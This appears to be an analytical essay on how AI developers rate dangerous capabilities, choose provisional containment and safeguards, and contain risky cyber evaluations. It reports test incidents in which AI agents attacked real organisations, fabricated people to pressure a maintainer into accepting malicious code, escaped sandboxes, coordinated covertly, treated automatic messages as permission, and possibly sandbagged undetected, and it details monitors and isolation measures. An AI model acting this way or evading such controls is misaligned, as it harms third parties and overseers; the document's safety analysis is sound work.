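Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required every model to meet one of a series of safety standards. The baseline was AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model needed ASL-3 if it reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. The second condition meant that if Anthropic could not interpret its own tests, it had to contain the model as if it were dangerous.

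*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before it had worked out whether ASL-2 would have been enough. The ASL-3 threshold concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-ins for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside red teams found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. In the planning trial, where people used a version without safeguards, the result was uncomfortably close to Anthropic's limit. The company said that reaching a conclusion from tests takes longer as models approach a threshold. It therefore assumed that Opus 4 had the ability covered by ASL-3, but it bounded the model's more dangerous ability by ruling out the need for ASL-4.

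Anthropic added classifiers that screened prompts and answers, at first only for biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that work on nearly any forbidden question, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also tightened security around the weights, mainly to prevent theft by criminals and other non-state actors. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company merely treats that way. Customers would see no difference on release day, but a developer that has only assumed an ability still has to determine whether the model has it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

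In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The testers had used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and special prompts where relevant, with mixed results:

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result |
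|---|---|
| Ten very hard biology questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Fifteen virology questions that o3 usually gets wrong | None right |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Designing new biological threats, with specialists judging | No significant help beyond existing resources |
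| Biological tasks that seven experts chose to try | Average success of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 |

The experts expected the model to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They also found mistakes that could delay a partly trained person by months. Some of SecureBio's results were probably too low, because the product seemed to change during testing and began answering after about 15 seconds of thought instead of working through many steps.

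OpenAI based its decision more on the trend than on any of these scores. Its earlier models were already close to High, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. Keren Gu, an OpenAI safety researcher, defended the decision to Fortune (2025), which listed safeguards such as refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. OpenAI later gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, for treating gpt-5-thinking as High.

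For hacking, OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from similarly imperfect evidence. It rated ChatGPT agent below High because the model performed about as well as o3, while acknowledging that better elicitation could substantially raise the scores. That is defensible if o3 was well below the threshold, but it makes the rating depend on the accuracy of o3's rating. Outsiders also could not fully assess the containment. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, complains that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its High security controls in place. Those controls matter because refusals and expert review cannot stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model.

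### Claude Mythos Preview, Fable and Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and started a $100 million initiative to secure critical software. The evidence for this decision was much better than for the one about Opus 4. The model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's practice network attack, in more than half of its attempts, though its success against well-defended companies was still an assumption. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, so the company must use its own judgement to choose containment.

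Limiting access to a model makes sense if defenders can use the head start to repair software before attackers get a similar one. The benefit shrinks if attackers already have one. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's model had similar benchmark scores. If those scores reflected ability in real attacks, the restriction gave defenders little extra time and kept a useful tool from many security teams. Anthropic therefore needed to know how much its model added to what attackers could already get, as well as how dangerous it was by itself.

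By June, Anthropic had begun releasing one model in two configurations. Fable is for general customers, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Cyber requests to Fable 5 went to an older model, so an ordinary programmer could use the new model for most things and still get an answer to a security question, though a weaker one.

The split does not make the underlying model less capable, so containment depends on whether the classifiers recognise cyber work and whether Anthropic approves the right organisations. The classifiers have many chances to detect an attack on a whole network, because it takes many requests, but only one chance to detect a single question about a flaw in a program. Fable's scores on openly described hacking tasks are weak evidence of how well the classifiers contain misuse, because criminals will disguise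 their requests. Anthropic would need to know how often disguised tasks reach the stronger model, and how much of an attack it completes before a classifier intervenes.

Anthropic had strong evidence of Mythos 5's hacking ability, but in biology it judged only hesitantly that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. It had to account for both in the two-configuration release.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

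In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. But only Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, got the added safeguard of classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through.

None of the three models reached Critical in cybersecurity, because in testing they could find flaws and build parts of an attack but could not complete one by themselves against hardened targets. This is a bounded ability, and the bound depends on the testers' budget and scaffold. Later evidence supports the bound for Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards for those tests, so the failures are evidence about Sol's ability, not about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

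With Astra, OpenAI moved from an assumed ability to a measured one within weeks. It announced in August that it could not rule out Critical, then had Astra look for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised it for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends.

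Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the result applied only to a weaker target. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. If the experts had not checked the browser version, OpenAI would have reported an ability that it had partly assumed. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

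Deciding whether Astra met the Critical threshold still took some judgement. One way to meet it is to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and one browser and one operating system are too few to show that. Irregular's tests were broader. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. OpenAI had good evidence that Astra could find and exploit such flaws, but weaker evidence about the range of systems it could break into.

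OpenAI loosened some of its containment after this measurement. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it only suspected the ability. After confirming the ability and strengthening its safeguards, it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with ordinary paying customers due to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the most powerful cyber features for trusted testers. Confirming a dangerous ability can allow a wider release if the developer learns what to block and for whom.

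That only works if the safeguards hold. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts against Astra would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers and account bans add barriers. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, although OpenAI's own automated searches found new ones, which it then addressed. These results measure particular safeguards or the effort of particular testers, so it remains uncertain how much of Astra's ability a persistent criminal can use.

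### The ratings for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, and uses separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the resulting decisions:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

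In cybersecurity, there is strong outside evidence for Astra, which solved all 12 of its runs at Zero Energy. In biology, OpenAI decided that both models meet High and that neither meets Critical, which would include helping an expert develop something new. Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. The fall is no reason to remove the safeguards, since weaker elicitation or ordinary variation could have caused it. The rise matters more, because the next containment decision depends on the Critical tests.

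The biological bound is also open to doubt because, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the previous Astra could sandbag without detection in tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. That does not mean it sandbagged on biology. But when GPT-6.2 Astra scores below Critical, OpenAI cannot rule out sandbagging just because its monitors detected nothing suspicious. Mowshowitz shares this worry. He doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he is not confident of that.

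In September, OpenAI rated the first Astra below High for self-improvement. The model had fixed 32 of the 41 bugs (78.05%) in a test based on real problems from OpenAI's research. With only 41 problems, the sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points in either direction, so a score just under a threshold would be a weak bound on the model's ability. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and strengthened its internal monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz welcomes these changes but does not expect them to be enough when it matters most.

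A rating also doesn't measure how well the containment works. Both GPT-6.2 models had the same cyber rating as the first Astra, but OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it made them refuse more high-risk requests. Without that change, a criminal could have got more help from them than from the first Astra.

### Matching containment to the threat

A developer can respond to a high score with expensive safeguards and still fail to block the most likely route to harm, because the right safeguard depends on who would use the ability and how they would get it.

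| Threat | Evidence needed | Containment that addresses it | Containment that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice misuse | The model can guide an unskilled person through a long task | Refusals, classifiers, account bans | Weight security alone |
| Expert misuse | The model adds something that a specialist could not easily get elsewhere | Checks on people and institutions, review across conversations, limits on specialist answers | Filters that look for long tutoring |
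| Theft of weights | What the model can do with its safeguards removed and further training | Limits on staff access and outgoing data | Refusals and customer checks |
| Autonomous action | What the model can do alone, and how often it exceeds its instructions | Narrow permissions, monitoring, the power to stop a run | Customer checks |

Anthropic and OpenAI both designed their biology safeguards assuming that misuse takes a long time. Experts told Anthropic that most of the danger came from help with slow processes over many conversations, so its ASL-3 measures did not aim to block single, easily found facts. OpenAI likewise worried less about one bad answer getting through, because it expected an attacker to need repeated, tailored help.

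Monitoring for long tutoring seems right for novices, who make many mistakes and have to keep asking, but it may be wrong for a virologist who needs one good idea. If a developer takes a high biology score to mean that the model helps novices, when it mainly helps experts, the developer will improve its detection of long tutoring and miss a single short, professional-sounding question. Experts who used ChatGPT agent saw the largest benefit for people who already had laboratory experience, which gives some reason for concern. OpenAI is now preparing for the Critical level with four expert-focused scenarios and a two-day workshop that brought together 25 specialists. This work identified bottlenecks such as novel design and laboratory automation, which need different tests from those for novices.

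Preventing weight theft requires controls that customers never notice. Anthropic used more than 100 for ASL-3, and began limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which takes advantage of the model's size. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte a second, giving the security team far longer to notice. The limit doesn't stop distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original's answers, so OpenAI strengthened separate protections against that for GPT-6.2.

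Autonomous action is the easiest threat to confuse with misuse, because the same hacking skill matters for both. OpenAI placed models in a simulated cyber test where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Checking customers more carefully would not prevent such attacks, because the model could attack somebody else's system even when an honest security researcher gave it a legitimate task. A developer might still respond that way if it mistook the 56% for a sign of danger from criminals.

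Trusted access can even increase this danger. Approved users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, get fewer refusals on cyber work, so a model that exceeds its instructions has more freedom to do damage when working for them. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring for unauthorised actions when they relax misuse filters. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of a specialist model, describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

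For Astra, OpenAI treated misuse and unauthorised action as separate problems. Inside the company, it encrypted saved copies of the model, required an alignment evaluation before internal use and paused work that did not meet the new rules. Outside the company, a second system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. It runs at the same time as the agent, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. Customers who run long tasks through such requests have weaker protection, even though the model has the same rating everywhere.

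### Whether to act on an ability nobody has ruled out

The best argument for acting early is that both tests and safeguards take time. In the largest laboratory trial, the participants' work alone lasted eight weeks, longer than companies usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. With preparation and analysis added, a developer that waited for proof might get it only after customers had moved on to a newer model. Anthropic also wanted practice with the ASL-3 protections. It had started preparing them before it had a model that clearly needed them, and expected the first version to have faults. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent for similar reasons, calling it a precautionary approach that other developers could follow.

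But restricting access can make a model much less useful, especially for defensive work. On OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of tasks that involved proving a flaw was exploitable, which defenders do to decide what to repair first. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A small company without approval therefore loses most of this help, though both companies and individuals can apply.

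Biologists are less affected, but Astra refuses more of their harmless requests than Sol did. In SecureBio's test of the safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Ordinary questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless, so most users will see a lower refusal rate.

A simple calculation shows when provisional containment is worth it. Let q be the chance that the model has the ability, H the monthly harm it would add if uncontained, e the share of that harm that containment prevents, and C the monthly cost to legitimate users. Containment is worth its cost when

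q × e × H > C

In the earlier invented estimate, the model would add $60 million of harm a year, or $5 million a month. If containment prevents 80% of that harm and costs users $1 million a month, it is worthwhile once q exceeds 25%. The expected result is a gain of $1 million a month at q = 50% and a loss of $600,000 a month at q = 10%. Nobody knows these figures precisely, but the formula shows why a developer should accept much weaker evidence when the risk is a catastrophic biological attack than when it is ordinary fraud. It also suggests choosing narrow safeguards before broad ones, because they lower C.

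The formula leaves out the developer's incentive to test. Suppose a $100,000 test would settle whether the model has the ability, and the chance that it does is again 50%. If the model lacks the ability, lifting the containment would save users $1 million a month. The expected saving is therefore $500,000 a month, and the test pays for itself in about six days. But if the developer bears only 5% of the cost to users, its own expected saving is $25,000 a month, and the test takes four months to pay for itself. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after eleven weeks. A developer on that schedule would replace the model before recovering the cost of the test, so it could reasonably decide, from its own point of view, never to run it.

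The most serious objection to precautionary ratings is that a company can make a sensible decision at each release and still end up, after several releases, with expensive safeguards and no better idea of what its models can do. If the rating is too high, researchers lose useful tools with no benefit to safety. If it is too low or concerns the wrong threat, the company is less likely to find out because it believes it has already been careful. Outsiders have trouble judging whether the rating is right, since "treated as High" can be based on anything from strong evidence to a guess.

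Precaution is still the better default when the harm could be severe and the developer can reverse the decision. But the developer should say which ability it has assumed, name the test that would show whether the model has it, and set a date for running that test. If the date passes without a result, the developer should have to justify the restriction again rather than carry it over to the next model. The safeguards should stay in place in the meantime, or a developer could escape them by delaying the test. Publishing a model's weights needs a stricter rule because it can't be reversed.

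### A decision table

In the running example, 25 successes in 100 runs on undefended networks justify restrictions aimed at criminals who attack companies whose networks nobody monitors. The developer should plan a test with active defenders before it restricts everyone. The table applies the same reasoning to other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Provisional containment | Test that would justify loosening it | Test that would justify tightening it |
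|---|---|---|---|
| Measured under realistic conditions | Keep the dangerous functions for vetted users and monitor what agents do | Well-resourced red teams cannot get the ability past the safeguards | A red team gets most of the ability with ordinary access, or the model succeeds against harder targets |
| Measured in a scenario that supplied some steps | Restrict actors who already have what the scenario supplied, and set a date for a rerun | Success falls well below the threshold when testers remove the help | Success stays high without the help |
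| Bounded, with a full safety margin | Ordinary safeguards and regular retests | A second team, with fine-tuning and a larger budget, gets no further, so retests can be less frequent | Any of these brings the score within the margin |
| Bounded, but within the margin | Stronger safeguards until the next test, with the weights kept private | New tasks and more runs restore the full margin | The model completes a task that represents the threshold |
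| Assumed from a trend or unclear tests | Safeguards for the suspected threat, with a named test and a date | A trial large enough to detect the harmful effect rules it out | The trial finds the effect, or experts get help that novices could not use |
| Assumed, with publication of the weights planned | Delay publication | Fine-tuning as a capable attacker would leaves a margin for future methods | The fine-tuned model reaches the threshold, so the weights stay private |

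## Containing the test itself

The tests used to decide whether to loosen or tighten containment are themselves hazardous. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off its filters, use a version that doesn't refuse, and give it tools, a large budget and many attempts. The test environment therefore has to contain the model at its most capable, before anyone has measured how capable that is.

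AISI acknowledges in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that models become harder to evaluate safely as they become more capable. To protect other systems, testers usually run the model's actions in an isolated sandbox. But each limit on the sandbox takes away something a real attacker would have, so testers are tempted to leave gaps. In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed tests in which models had reached real people or companies.

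### AISI's July incident

AISI compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

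In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages to strangers, and one left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

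| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These shares are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. OpenAI (2026) explained that in the one GPT-5.6 Sol run, the model used access that another company's agent had left publicly available.

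AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but agents also broke rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

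The activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In August, AISI could not say how far the agents had understood that they were acting on real people. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project.

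AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around 1 October, after AISI made three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened control over internet access, so testers must now justify it each time instead of granting it by default. It added live monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also redesigned the tests and their environments, with checks that the model can solve each task by the intended route.

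### What failed in the other incidents

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began checking its own records, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. It reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organisations.

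Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, which left the internet connected. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models got into real systems through common weaknesses such as poor passwords. One reached a working company database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Two of the three organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which Muncaster (2026) covers in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

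OpenAI had a similar incident at Irregular. An invented target's name happened to match a real website's address, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the model attacked the real site.

The Hugging Face incident was different because the agents got out of supposedly secure environments inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, treats the case as an early example of strong capabilities and loss of control making each other worse.

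| Incident | Configuration | Estimate of ability | Assumption about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Minor: a prompt error in some runs | Contributed: AISI was slow to reconsider internet access as models improved | Main failure: AISI expected agents to use the internet only for their tools |
| Anthropic, at Irregular | Main failure: the internet was left on | Minor: the models used ordinary weaknesses | Contributed: the models kept attacking real systems |
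| OpenAI, at Irregular | Main failure: an accidental connection and an unlucky name | Minor: the site had a basic weakness | Minor: the model apparently mistook the site for its target |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Possibly contributed | Probably the main failure: the isolation was too weak for these agents | Contributed: the agents worked together outside their task |

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Testers can catch an accidental connection by checking from inside the environment, before every series of runs, that nothing outside responds. That check would not have helped AISI, whose connection was working as intended. A rule against contacting outsiders might have, but it would be a weak defence against agents that can break out of their sandbox.

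Correcting the configuration also does not change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning here means explaining away evidence that conflicts with what the model already believes, such as signs that a target is real.

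For the most part, Anthropic's only defence had been the configuration of the test environment, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic详解7·30安全事件* (2026). It has since added classifiers that check for attempts to leave the environment and for accidental internet access. They can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert staff. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and has unreleased models try to break out of it, so that staff can fix the weaknesses the models find.

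The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, though Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected this. AISI has no model to sell, and getting in through a weak password does little to show that a model is powerful.

### What closed tests keep and lose

Testers can avoid most of this danger by replacing the live internet with a closed range or simulated tools. A closed range is a real network of machines with no outside connection. With simulated tools, another language model writes the replies that a computer or person might give, so the tested model's actions have no real effect.

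| Set-up | What testers can still observe | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Nearly everything a real attacker could do | Control over who gets hurt |
| Closed range | Whether an attack on real software works | Current outside information, strangers to deceive, and routes the builders did not include |
| Simulated tools | What the model tries to do, including to people | Whether any of it would work |

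AISI used simulated tools to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by a language model, that resemble the July incident. In each, Astra faced a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Claude Opus 5 simulated most of the environment. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, were off.

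Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of samples, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs used up their budget before reaching that stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. But the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so 29% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary tests.

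Simulation let the researchers repeat dangerous situations and change one detail at a time. They took the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49. Testers should include such a line, but they cannot rely on it, because at a rate of 4 in 49, 50 independent runs would have about a 99% chance of including at least one attack.

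The simulation also exposed a weakness in a common scaffold. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the scaffold automatically sent its standard instruction to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic. A default reply that refuses permission for anything outside the scope would be safer, and testers could also use it on real ranges.

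The test provided almost no evidence about whether the attacks would have succeeded. If a simulated maintainer accepts the malicious code, that reflects Opus 5's idea of a maintainer, and in July a real maintainer refused. Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes used its doubts to justify an attack. It found some real errors in the simulation but imagined others, such as a missing character in a string that was complete. Souly and colleagues think these doubts may have increased the number of attacks. They still consider the behaviour worrying, partly because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real.

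A closed range is better for measuring ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy showed a large advance without harming anybody. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Testers can also copy tools and reference material into the range, which addresses the main reason AISI gave for allowing internet access. They still cannot observe how well the model would find fresh information or deceive a stranger. Because criminals can use the whole internet, a score from a closed range may be too low, and a developer should widen its safety margin to allow for that.

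Tests should be closed by default because a live test can harm people who never agreed to take part, whereas spending too much on elicitation mostly wastes the testers' own money. A live test would measure a model's ability directly instead of relying on a margin, which is a guess. Testers should still connect a model to the outside only when a containment decision depends on something they can't learn otherwise.

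### A staged procedure

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, covers cyber tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with its safeguards reduced. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse each form of access, limiting the agent's permissions, and using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also advises testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown, use the lessons of each evaluation to improve the next, and not rely solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. The procedure below arranges these measures in stages.

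Before the first run, the developer sets provisional containment for a level of ability estimated from the previous model and the trend. Suppose the previous model could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every four months. A new model four months later should manage eight-hour tasks. AISI reports that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends, so the developer adds another doubling as a margin and prepares to contain a model that can complete sixteen-hour tasks. It uses the same assumption to decide how to protect the model's weights and restrict staff access.

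Human specialists and the previous model try to escape the sandbox before the new model goes in. AISI has built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape, and has used leading models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Testers should also check what information the environment reveals. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

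**Raising tools and budget.** The developer then gives the model more in each stage:

| Stage | What the model gets | What the developer needs before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Safeguards off, with every tool simulated and some tasks that have no permitted solution | A rough idea of how often the model leaves its scope, and of what provokes it |
| 2. Small closed test | Real tools in a closed range, with 1 million tokens per run | Proof that nothing outside responds, and that the monitor catches violations staged by the testers |
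| 3. Full closed test | The full scaffold and helper agents, with the budget rising about threefold at a time to 100 million tokens | Results within the level of ability that the environment was built to hold |
| 4. Limited outside access | A short list of approved sites, with a person watching | A written reason why the decision depends on it |

The impossible tasks belong in the first stage because they seem to provoke the worst behaviour, and that behaviour does no damage in a simulation. The developer also needs enough runs to catch a model leaving its scope. If a model did so as often as Mythos 5 did in July, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of showing it at least once. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, ten runs would have only a 25% chance, and the developer would need about 100 for a 94% chance.

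A clean record at one stage is limited evidence about the next. For example, a run of 1 million tokens is far too short for any model to finish The Last Ones. The budget should therefore rise in small steps, with the monitor running throughout.

The developer writes the stopping rules before the test, when nobody is waiting for a result yet. A run should end automatically if the model contacts anything outside the approved list, uses a credential that nobody gave it, or tries to reach a real person. The whole series of runs should stop if an action affects an outside system, if the monitor or the logs fail, or if the model exceeds the assumed level of ability.

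Automatic stops can also lower the score. If the monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000, a run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of ending early. Some long attacks would then appear to have failed when in fact the monitor had interrupted them. If an action is merely suspicious, the monitor can pause the run until a person has reviewed it. Testers should repeat any run that the monitor ended by mistake.

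When an outside company runs the test, both sides need to agree on these rules and on who checks the isolation. After the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI said it would review how it and its partners agree on test scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident reporting. RUSI, a British defence think tank, has worked with 39 experts on a matrix of the security risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access (RUSI, 2026).

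After each stage, reviewers who did not run the test read a sample of transcripts and compare the results with the ability the model was assumed to have. If the model has done better than expected, the developer strengthens the test environment before continuing and tightens the limits on staff who already use the model for other work. If it has done worse, the developer should wait until the full test budget has been used before relaxing any restrictions.

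All this takes time that developers often lack before a release. They can run the simulated stage on an unfinished version of the model, but may still not get to the full closed test. A developer that doesn't get there has a score from weak elicitation. It should report which stage it reached and keep the provisional containment in place, because a test cut short for safety or speed cannot show that the model is safe to release.
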